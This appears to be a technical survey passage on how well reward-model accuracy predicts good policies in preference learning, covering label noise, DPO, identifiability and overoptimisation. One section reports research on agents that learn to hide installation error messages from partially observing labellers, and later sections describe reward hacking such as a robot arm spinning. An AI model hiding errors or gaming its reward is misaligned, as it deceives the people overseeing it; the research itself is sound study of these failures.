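Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes far less computation than the more direct test, which is to train a policy with it and have people judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser by reinforcement learning, whereas measuring accuracy only requires running the finished reward model on a few thousand reserved pairs. Developers can also write pairs that test for a particular weakness. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits, and their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6%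 of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This revealed a bias towards longer summaries that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden, but it is still a test of accuracy, on more carefully chosen pairs.

The last premise is in doubt. Below 100% accuracy, the effect of an improvement depends on which pairs the model still gets wrong, as the three-answer example shows. It is natural to expect progress towards 100% to help, because a model that ordered every possible pair correctly would always put the best answer first, but the other premises give no reason to think that the remaining mistakes will be harmless. Only experiments that train policies on reward models of different accuracy can settle this.

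### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that for every pair, 75% of people prefer one answer and 25% the other, and that each test label comes from one person picked at random. A model that always predicts the majority view matches 75% of the labels. No model that sees only the two answers can do better on average, so a score of 75% could come from a model with no faults.

Human labellers often disagree about which response is better. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of preference labels at 60% to 75%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% agreement with the collected preferences for summarisation, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. For news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Their larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, although it had trained only on summaries of Reddit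 posts.

It would be easy to conclude that this model had reached its limit, but agreement between two people isn't the same as the ceiling. If each person sides with the majority 75% of the time, two people agree when both do so or neither does, which is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Working backwards from 66.9% agreement, the ceiling would be 79% if all pairs were equally hard. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be 67%. A model at 66.5% could have reached its limit or still be 12 points below it, and the agreement rate alone doesn't settle which. (The calculation assumes that labellers judge independently and come from the same population.)

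The ceiling also depends on which pairs are tested. To imitate human error, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes simulated labellers less reliable when two answers have similar scores. At the default setting, the labeller picks the better answer 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3, and 52% when they differ by 0.1. A test set full of close pairs therefore has a low ceiling, so accuracies from different test sets are hard to compare.

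Better labeling procedures can raise the ceiling. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, clearer instructions raised the rate of non-conflicting comparisons between annotators from 0.63 to 0.75. In *DMoERM*, annotators agreed more on the overall choice when they first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic. Taking the majority of several labels also helps. If annotators side with the population's majority view 75% of the time, the majority of three labels matches that view 84% of the time.

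Noise in the training labels is a separate problem, and it can have surprisingly little effect on accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some training pairs hardly changed the models' performance until the noise became heavy. Some arithmetic suggests why. If 88% of people prefer one answer to another and a quarter of the labels flip at random, 69% of the labels still favour it. The best-fitting gap in reward shrinks from 2 to 0.8, but the order of the two answers stays the same, and with enough data the model can learn it.

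The noise may still do harm later. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a simulator for research on human feedback, tested reward models with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. When the simulated labels had no noise, the chosen answers kept improving as N grew. Adding noise produced most of the *overoptimisation*, in which selecting harder for a high score stops improving the answers and starts to make them worse. *AlpacaFarm* used 25% noise because that was the lowest level tried that had this effect. The experiment therefore shows that noise can cause overoptimisation, but not how much of it ordinary human disagreement causes.

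### Fewer labels for simulated robots

Language datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons, but a robot's user may be willing to answer only a few hundred. Research on control tasks has therefore concentrated on learning a good reward from as few labels as possible. Papers on these tasks usually report how well the policy performs under the hidden reward, so they treat the reward model's accuracy more as a means to that performance than as a result to report.

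One approach is to choose the questions carefully. Many systems still follow Christiano and colleagues and ask people about the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree most. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, has the agent explore before people are asked anything, so that questions aren't wasted on clips of random movement. While exploring, the agent gets a built-in reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen.

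Another approach uses the agent's unlabelled experience. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) trains part of the reward model to predict an internal description of the next situation from the current situation and an action. This requires no human labels, so the model can train on every step the agent takes. A final layer then learns the preferences from the labelled clips. With 50 simulated labels, adding this to PEBBLE raised performance on a four-legged walking task from 38% to 83% of what the true reward achieves, and on a two-legged one from 21% to 66%. These figures are for the better of two versions of the method on each task. One version failed completely on both object-manipulation tasks, and with 10,000 labels the other did no better than plain PEBBLE at pressing a button.

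Wrong labels matter more when there are so few. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which an error rate of only 10% badly damaged performance. Its own tests suggest that trying to use fewer labels can make the problem worse. When simulated labellers made mistakes, three methods designed to need fewer labels than PEBBLE generally did worse than PEBBLE.

### How RIME filters labels

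RIME extends PEBBLE with a filter for wrong labels. The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. A label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it.

1. During the exploration phase, before any labels exist, the program trains the reward model to predict the built-in exploration reward. PEBBLE starts labelling with an untrained reward model, and performance drops sharply at that point. The early training softens the drop and gives the filter a better starting point.
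2. After collecting a batch of labels, the program computes how far each one is from the model's prediction. For a clear choice, this distance equals the cross-entropy loss.
3. The program trusts labels whose distance is below a threshold that it recalculates as training goes on.
4. If the distance is above 3 ln 10, about 6.9, the model gave the labelled choice a chance of less than one in a thousand. The program assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
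5. The reward model trains on the trusted and reversed labels, and ignores the rest in that update.

The threshold comes from a short derivation. Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. The model then gives the true choice a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a flipped label gets at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ and has a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

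At ρ = 0.1, every flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35, well above the losses of correct labels. At ρ = 0.69, a flipped label can have the same loss as a correct one, so the filter cannot separate them. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update. It also adds a margin for the spread of the distances, because correct labels about unfamiliar behaviour can have high losses too. This margin starts large and shrinks.

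Cheng and colleagues tested six simulated tasks at five error rates of up to 30%, with ten runs each. The table gives averages over all error rates.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (return) | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah, running (return) | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped, walking (return) | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 50% | 86% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (success) | 19% | 52% |
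| Hammering (success) | 26% | 42% |

RIME did much better on most tasks, but the results varied widely, and it still needed more labels. On the Walker task with 500 labels, its return fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 493 at 30%, and doubling the labels raised it only to 741. Both parts of the method contributed to that last result, since the return was 457 with the filter alone and 483 with the early training alone.

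Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for teaching Hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips, while PEBBLE did much worse. If those errors had been spread evenly, each answer would have carried about 0.03 bits, or 3 bits in total, which seems too little to describe a backflip. If instead the students had been right about 20 clear pairs and guessed on 80 close ones, the error rate would also be 40%, but the clear pairs alone could carry up to 20 bits. The second pattern seems more likely and would suit a filter like RIME's. Such a filter is riskier when a surprising label is correct, for example when it reflects someone's unusual but real preferences.

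### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it challenges the premise that the task can reach the policy only through one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the exact optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

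$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response that would take a great deal of computation to estimate. It cancels, because it is the same for any two responses to one prompt and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. The first term remains, and researchers call it the policy's *implicit reward*. It is high for a response that training has made much more likely than it was before. DPO puts this term into the cross-entropy loss in place of a reward model's score and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons.

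Suppose β is 0.1, and the chosen response has become eight times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. Their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × (ln 8 + ln 2), about 0.28, so the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 57%. Training keeps widening this gap, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summarisation and dialogue.

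A separate reward model is therefore optional, but a DPO policy still contains a reward function, and anyone can measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. An and colleagues also trained policies without a separate reward model, in control tasks. They found that a learned reward for Hopper matched the true reward poorly, so they trained policies to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. With 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, this approach matched or beat methods with a learned reward on every task they tried. However, most of their clips had no labels, so they used a network that predicts people's preferences to label them, and the policy still depended on how accurate those predictions were.

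### Why a separate reward model may still help

DPO uses the same comparisons in fewer steps, so training a reward model first seems unnecessary. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealised setting, both procedures lead to the same policies. This requires that the policies and the reward models can express the same set of reward functions, and that training always finds the exact optimum. The reward model cannot add information about people's preferences, because all its information comes from the comparisons and the language model it started as.

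In practice, training a separate reward model first helped. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares plain DPO with this two-stage procedure on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO loss. In the two-stage procedure, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The language model GPT-4o then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, plain DPO won 49.7% of the time and the two-stage procedure won 56.1%, after the same number of training steps. A second pass of plain DPO reached 52.2%, while plain DPO followed by a round with the reward model reached 59.3%.

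Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so a few comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that the judge rates highly. If so, the advantage of using a reward model should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and in two experiments it nearly did. For two-word summaries, the extra round with a reward model added about one percentage point. It added nothing when preferences were determined by word overlap with a reference summary hidden from the models. The experiments used fairly small models, and a language model did the final judging, but the results could have contradicted the hypothesis and didn't.

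Razin and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can rank correct answers above wrong ones by any chosen margin δ while the policy becomes at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times likelier to produce a correct answer. If that factor is 7 and the starting chance is one in a billion, the policy can reliably recognise correct answers but will write one at most seven times in a billion. They confirmed this on a puzzle that requires finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, but its policy never produced a valid route. A policy can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them. This leaves open whether learning to judge this way takes more data on ordinary text than training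 a separate reward model, which is closer to what Swamy and colleagues claim.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. A separate reward model scores an internal representation, in which the two responses can be close together. In their tests, separate models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit ones did as well or better when the topic changed from general chat to mathematics or code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit rewards lost an average of 3% in accuracy across five kinds of unfamiliar data, and 7% at worst.

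*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also connects such differences to behaviour. In its experiments, separate reward models gave held-out human choices the highest likelihood, followed by implicit rewards trained without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit rewards. Best-of-N selection produced the same ranking when N was large enough. This mildly supports the idea that better agreement with comparisons leads to better behaviour, but the experiments cover only three kinds of reward model on one task, and selecting among finished answers applies less optimisation pressure to a reward model than training a policy against it.

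## What comparisons leave undetermined

Correct pairwise rankings are enough to identify the best of several finished answers, but they don't guarantee good behaviour when the comparisons are between clips. A clip shows only part of an episode, and an agent often has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Two reward functions can therefore agree with every comparison anyone makes and still lead to different behaviour. More labels or more careful labellers won't help when this happens.

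### What unlimited labels would reveal

Something is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how far this holds for rewards. They describe a source of data as a function $f$, which takes a reward function and returns everything a learner could find out from unlimited data, such as how often people would pick each clip in every pair. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no learner can tell the two reward functions apart. Whatever the developer wants from the reward, such as the best policy, is another function $g$. The data are good enough for that purpose if, for every pair of reward functions,

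$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't affect the best policy. Another is *potential shaping*, which gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is minus the number of steps to an exit. The agent then earns an extra point for each step towards the exit and loses one for each step away. All routes from one starting point to the exit collect the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which route is best.

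Skalse and colleagues prove exactly which changes to the reward preserve the best policies. Their condition uses a function $\Psi$ that gives each situation $s$ a value. An action's score in $s$ is its expected new reward plus the expected discounted $\Psi$ of the next situation. The best policies stay the same if and only if, for some choice of $\Psi$, this score equals $\Psi(s)$ for every action that was best before and is less than $\Psi(s)$ for every other action.

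They also work out what several kinds of comparison leave open, assuming that people judge a clip by its return.

| What people compare | How they choose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | Bradley-Terry formula | Rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Whole episodes | Bradley-Terry formula | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach; shaping with the same Φ at every start |
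| Clips of any length | Without error | Rewards for impossible steps; the overall scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |
| Lotteries over whole episodes | Without error | Rewards for unreachable steps; shaping with the same Φ at every start; the overall scale |

The top row leaves almost nothing undetermined, but it relies on some unusual comparisons. For example, people may compare a single step with an empty clip, which shows whether the step is worth more than nothing. Studies normally compare clips of equal length, which makes a large difference to what is left undetermined.

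### A constant added to every step

Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of −1 for every step until it leaves. Its return is −3 if it leaves after 3 steps and −10 if it leaves after 10, so leaving early is better. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these returns to 3 and 10. If nothing forces the agent out, the best policy is now to stay forever.

Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal this change. If both clips last 3 steps, both returns rise by 6, so the difference between them stays the same. A reward model could therefore predict every choice perfectly and still train the agent to stay in the corridor.

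In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this can happen when episodes that start from the same situation can differ in length. In their grid-world tasks, reward learning failed badly unless they corrected for it. If all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every return. This is one reason to remove episode endings, as Christiano and colleagues did. The constant is also harmless for a language model that writes one response and stops, because every episode includes it exactly once.

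### The same order, a different gamble

Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, and an agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or accept an even gamble between the other two. It should gamble, because the gamble is worth 5 on average. If the outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10 instead, it should take the middle one. A labeller who compares the outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, because the order of the outcomes is the same, so a reward model's accuracy at predicting those answers doesn't show which case is true.

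Noisy labels can carry more information than noiseless ones. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the middle outcome to the worst one 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more, and 99.99% of the time when it is worth 9 more. With enough repeated labels, these rates reveal the sizes of the gaps, and so whether the gamble is worth taking. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than perfect ones. Keeping only the majority verdict on each pair makes labels more reliable but discards this information. Enough direct comparisons between gambles and the middle outcome would also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps, even without noise.

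Choice rates show how large the gaps are only if mistakes depend on the gaps in the way the formula assumes. Suppose people know which outcome is better but press the wrong key 10% of the time, whatever the gap. They then choose the better outcome 90% of the time in all three pairs. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted model puts the middle outcome halfway between the others, whatever its true value, and an agent trained on it would be indifferent to the gamble. (An unknown overall noise level would be harmless, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor.) *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats error-free preferences separately for this reason. It uses linear programming to find a reward function that fits them, but no fitting method can recover gap sizes that the answers don't contain.

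### Close calls and overlooked differences

People may also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others because some differences are hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice, which the Bradley-Terry formula sets equal to the difference in reward Δ, as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a tendency to pick one option regardless of quality, perhaps because of its format or screen position. An even split between two answers could mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious mistake that hardly anyone spotted. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a tie.

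Xing proves that choice rates alone cannot separate reward from attention and default tendencies. Any ranking of the answers can reproduce the data under some combination of attention and default tendencies, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because the difference is easy to see. If each pair appears equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the fitted model ranks B first.

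To look for signs of such distortions, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes between 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes was cyclic, meaning that giving each model a single score could not reproduce it. In simulated votes that did follow single scores, chance produced 2.5% cyclic variation on average and rarely more than 3.5%. The excess was statistically significant but small, so single scores still described the votes well. It fell just short of significance when ties counted as half a win. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce cycles, so the result doesn't show that inattention is the cause.

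Recording how long people take to choose might help to separate close calls from overlooked differences. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a choice. But this task tests eyesight rather than values, and the time people take to compare two long answers also depends on many other things.

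### Total reward or good decisions

The standard method assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by its regret, or shortfall from the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

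where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would still collect from situation $s$. In the corridor, with −1 per step, an agent five steps from the exit has $V^* = -5$. After two steps towards the exit, it has collected −2 and $V^*$ is −3, so its regret is 0. After two steps away from the exit, it has also collected −2, but $V^*$ is −7, so its regret is 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between the two clips. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same logistic formula and predicts that 98% will choose the clip that approaches the exit.

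When outcomes depend partly on chance, the regret model compares each action's expected return with that of the best available action. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited labels for all pairs of clips determine the best policies. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each situation. The result holds with or without noise in the labels.

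They also prove that the partial-return model has no such guarantee in three settings:

- **Labels without noise.** In a choice between a safe action and a gamble, partial return ranks a win above the safe result and a loss below it, whatever the odds and prizes. Regret ranks the better decision higher, so the labels show which action to take.
- **Episodes of different lengths.** Adding a constant to every step can reverse the best policy without affecting comparisons by partial return. It does affect comparisons by regret, because it changes which actions are best.
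- **Clips of one step with an unknown discount factor.** At γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 in five steps' time is worth 1.90, so it is better than a reward of 1 now. At γ = 0.8, it is worth only 0.66. Comparing the partial returns of single steps can show that people like 2 more than 1, but not how long they would wait for it.

The last problem can affect language models, since researchers usually treat a whole response as a single step. This makes no difference if the episode ends with that response, but it could matter when training on longer conversations.

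The regret model's guarantee assumes that labellers can already recognise optimal behaviour. They may not be able to in a task that people don't know how to do well. The method also takes more computation, because measuring regret under a candidate reward function requires solving the task for that function. Knox and colleagues avoid doing this repeatedly by estimating the values from a fixed set of policies.

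To find out how people choose, researchers taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a small amount. Excluding people who seemed not to understand the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. This means they typically gave the person's choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model described people better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

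The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model when trained on about 18 to 90 preferences, but both always did so with about 180 or more. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them. Still, the human evidence comes from one simple game whose rewards the participants had just learned.

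In a task without chance or discounting, the negative of a clip's regret equals its partial return under a reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$. If people choose by regret and the learner wrongly assumes they choose by partial return, it will still learn a reward function with the correct optimal policies, apart from the unknown constant. This may partly explain why the standard formula works as well as it does.

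### Labellers who see only part of the result

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands to install software while its user sees only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies labellers who form a belief about what probably happened and compare the expected returns under that belief. If the learning method assumes the labellers saw everything, it learns to reward whatever looks good to them.

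In one example, the agent can hide the error messages from an installation. If labellers aren't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, they prefer it to a log that shows a failure, and the policy learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if people overestimate its results more than the best policy's, which makes it look better than the best policy. The agent can also give up real reward to avoid looking bad, for example by printing a long log that the user would rather not read. They call this *overjustification*. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

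A developer who knew exactly what labellers saw and believed could correct for some of this. When labellers see everything and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of whole episodes determine the return $G$ of every episode up to one shared constant, which is enough to find the best policy. With partial observation, any return function of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

fits the choices equally well. Here $c$ is a constant, and $G'$ can be any return function that averages to zero under the labeller's beliefs, whatever the labeller sees.

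Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the labeller considers both equally likely. If success is worth 10 without suppression and 2 with it, the labeller values the log at 6. Swapping the two values also gives 6, so the labeller would make the same choices, but an agent trained on the swapped values would suppress error messages. In the example with the long log, the choices do determine the returns, so a correct model of the labeller would be enough to recover them.

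Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small cases, using a simulated labeller with known beliefs. The standard method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three cases. In one of those three, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. With real labellers, a developer would have to estimate their beliefs, which vary from person to person.

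The learner may also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a system that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's goal, from what it observes. Two conversations can lead to the same latest message but call for different rewards. A reward model cannot distinguish them from that message alone. It can use the whole history instead, but then it depends on a learned model of the hidden facts. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward has separate terms for having too few comparisons and for mistakes in the model of hidden facts, and collecting more comparisons reduces only the first.

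### Labellers who want different things

People also disagree because their values or circumstances differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who gave each label. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and asks whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the chatbot's users come from wealthier families and would rather see something else.

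Suppose a chatbot can include a piece of information that makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 20. The average benefit is 3.2, so the chatbot should include it, but 80% of users would vote against it. If the 20% gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the information out, yet every user would vote the same way as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons pooled across users cannot always determine which option has the higher average benefit.

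They also show that if each pair of options appears equally often, the standard method learns scores that follow a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks every option by its average chance of winning a comparison. The same rule put answer B ahead of answer A in the example about uneven attention. Under this rule, voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, so labellers could too. Pooling does recover the order of average benefits if people's individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This assumption is more plausible for random noise than for a minority with a strong need for one option.

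The researchers tested these ideas on a public dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't indicate which standard applied to which pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. The researchers then trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both halves. A developer can therefore use the low end of the range to avoid contentious answers without knowing why people disagree about them.

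Comparisons also don't fully determine the spread of an answer's possible scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives every answer an average score and a spread. Doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every predicted choice the same. If people also judge single answers against two fixed thresholds, both quantities can be determined.

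Asking the same person repeatedly would also help. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), enough repeated comparisons from one person who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would reveal that person's values up to a constant. But developers often have only a few comparisons from each of many anonymous users, too few to work out individual values or sort users into groups. The paper measures how much average benefit is lost as a result and proves an upper limit on the loss.

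*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that a fixed number of repeats per user may not be enough. Two populations can produce the same distribution of answers even though their average benefits rank the options in opposite orders. For example, suppose each user makes one comparison, and everyone in one population prefers the first option 55% of the time, which corresponds to an average gap in benefit of 0.2 in its favour. In another population, 60% of people prefer it 91% of the time and the other 40% prefer it 1% of the time. The first option still wins 55% of the votes, but the average gap is about 0.45 against it. Asking everyone twice would separate these two populations, because people in the divided one would repeat their answers more often, but other pairs of populations would still give the same distribution of answers.

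Using average benefit as the goal is a value judgment. That goal would serve the low-income students better, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even if we knew exactly what each person wants, we would still have to decide how to combine those wants.

### Predicting choices and recovering what people want

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately without having recovered what people want. In the corridor, installation and grant examples, a right and a wrong reward function predict the same choices, so no test on further choices of the same kind can tell them apart. A developer needs other evidence about how people choose, what they saw or whose interests the labels represent. Choices alone can test an assumption of this kind only if rival assumptions predict different choices, as when Knox and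 colleagues compared regret with partial return.

One reply is that a developer needs good behaviour rather than the true reward function, so if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the system learns. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by asking whether the remaining ambiguity affects the intended use. They conclude that, for finding the best policy in a fixed environment, the ambiguity in most of the data sources they study is harmless. Error-free comparisons are a notable exception when outcomes depend on chance. The reply works well for differences in scale and for potential shaping, but not for the corridor or the hidden error messages, where the undetermined part of the reward changes what the agent does.

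The reply is also weaker if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads half the time to a result worth 10 and half the time to one worth 0. If another reward function gives both results a value of 5, the action is worth 5 on average under either function, so people who judge by regret would make the same choices under both. If the action always leads to the worse result in a new environment, it is worth 0 under the first function and 5 under the second, so the best policy may differ. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data that depend only on the expected values of actions, which include comparisons by regret. Comparisons by partial return would distinguish the two functions, because under the first, people would prefer clips that show the better result. But these comparisons also do not determine the reward for anything that could not happen in the environment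 where people gave their labels.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so it may not be enough for two reward functions to agree on which policy is best. For example, one function might give answers A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 10, while another gives them 1, 0 and 10. Both rank C highest, but a policy that seldom produces C would learn to favour B over A under the first function and A over B under the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only which ones are best.

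## Why an accurate reward model can fail once a policy is trained on it

A reward model's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, all weighted equally. Policy training searches for the outputs that the model scores highest, so a mistake that barely changes the average can determine which outputs the search finds.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible outputs and ranks them all correctly except the worst, which it puts first. The outputs form 499,500 pairs, and the model is wrong only on the 999 that include the worst output, so its accuracy is 99.8%. But a policy that fully maximises the score will always produce the worst output.

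Milder optimisation would still help. Suppose all outputs are initially equally likely and their intended rewards rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of best-of-N sampling as the number of draws grows.

| N | Chance of drawing the worst output | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

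The reward model's score for the chosen output keeps rising with N, but the intended reward peaks at about N = 31 and then falls. This pattern is called overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training a policy on a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but the true reward improves only at first and then often gets worse.

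### Outputs that the test didn't cover

In this example, the test pairs included the mistake. A real test set usually comes from the same source as the reward model's training data, such as responses the policy generated before reinforcement learning. As training changes the policy, it produces different kinds of responses, and the measured accuracy may no longer apply to them. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it handles later.

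Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not their scores are accurate, so the policy tends to shift towards outputs that the reward model overrates, as when the Pong agent learned to volley endlessly.

### A robot arm that spins

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward model can have high test accuracy and still produce a policy that behaves badly. They used simulated robots that had to touch a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A simulated labeller that made no mistakes compared whole episodes, which came from an expert policy that took random actions at rates from 0% to 100%. The largest training set had 52,326 pairs, and the test set had 1,770 pairs from separate episodes.

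The researchers then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy above the better one. Reinforcement learning had therefore found what the model rewarded, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures.

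In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the training episodes, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The training data didn't include spinning this fast, and at that speed the bonus exceeded the reward for touching the target. Speed was a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlated with the true reward in the training data but didn't affect it. Removing such features from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the robot's performance on this task.

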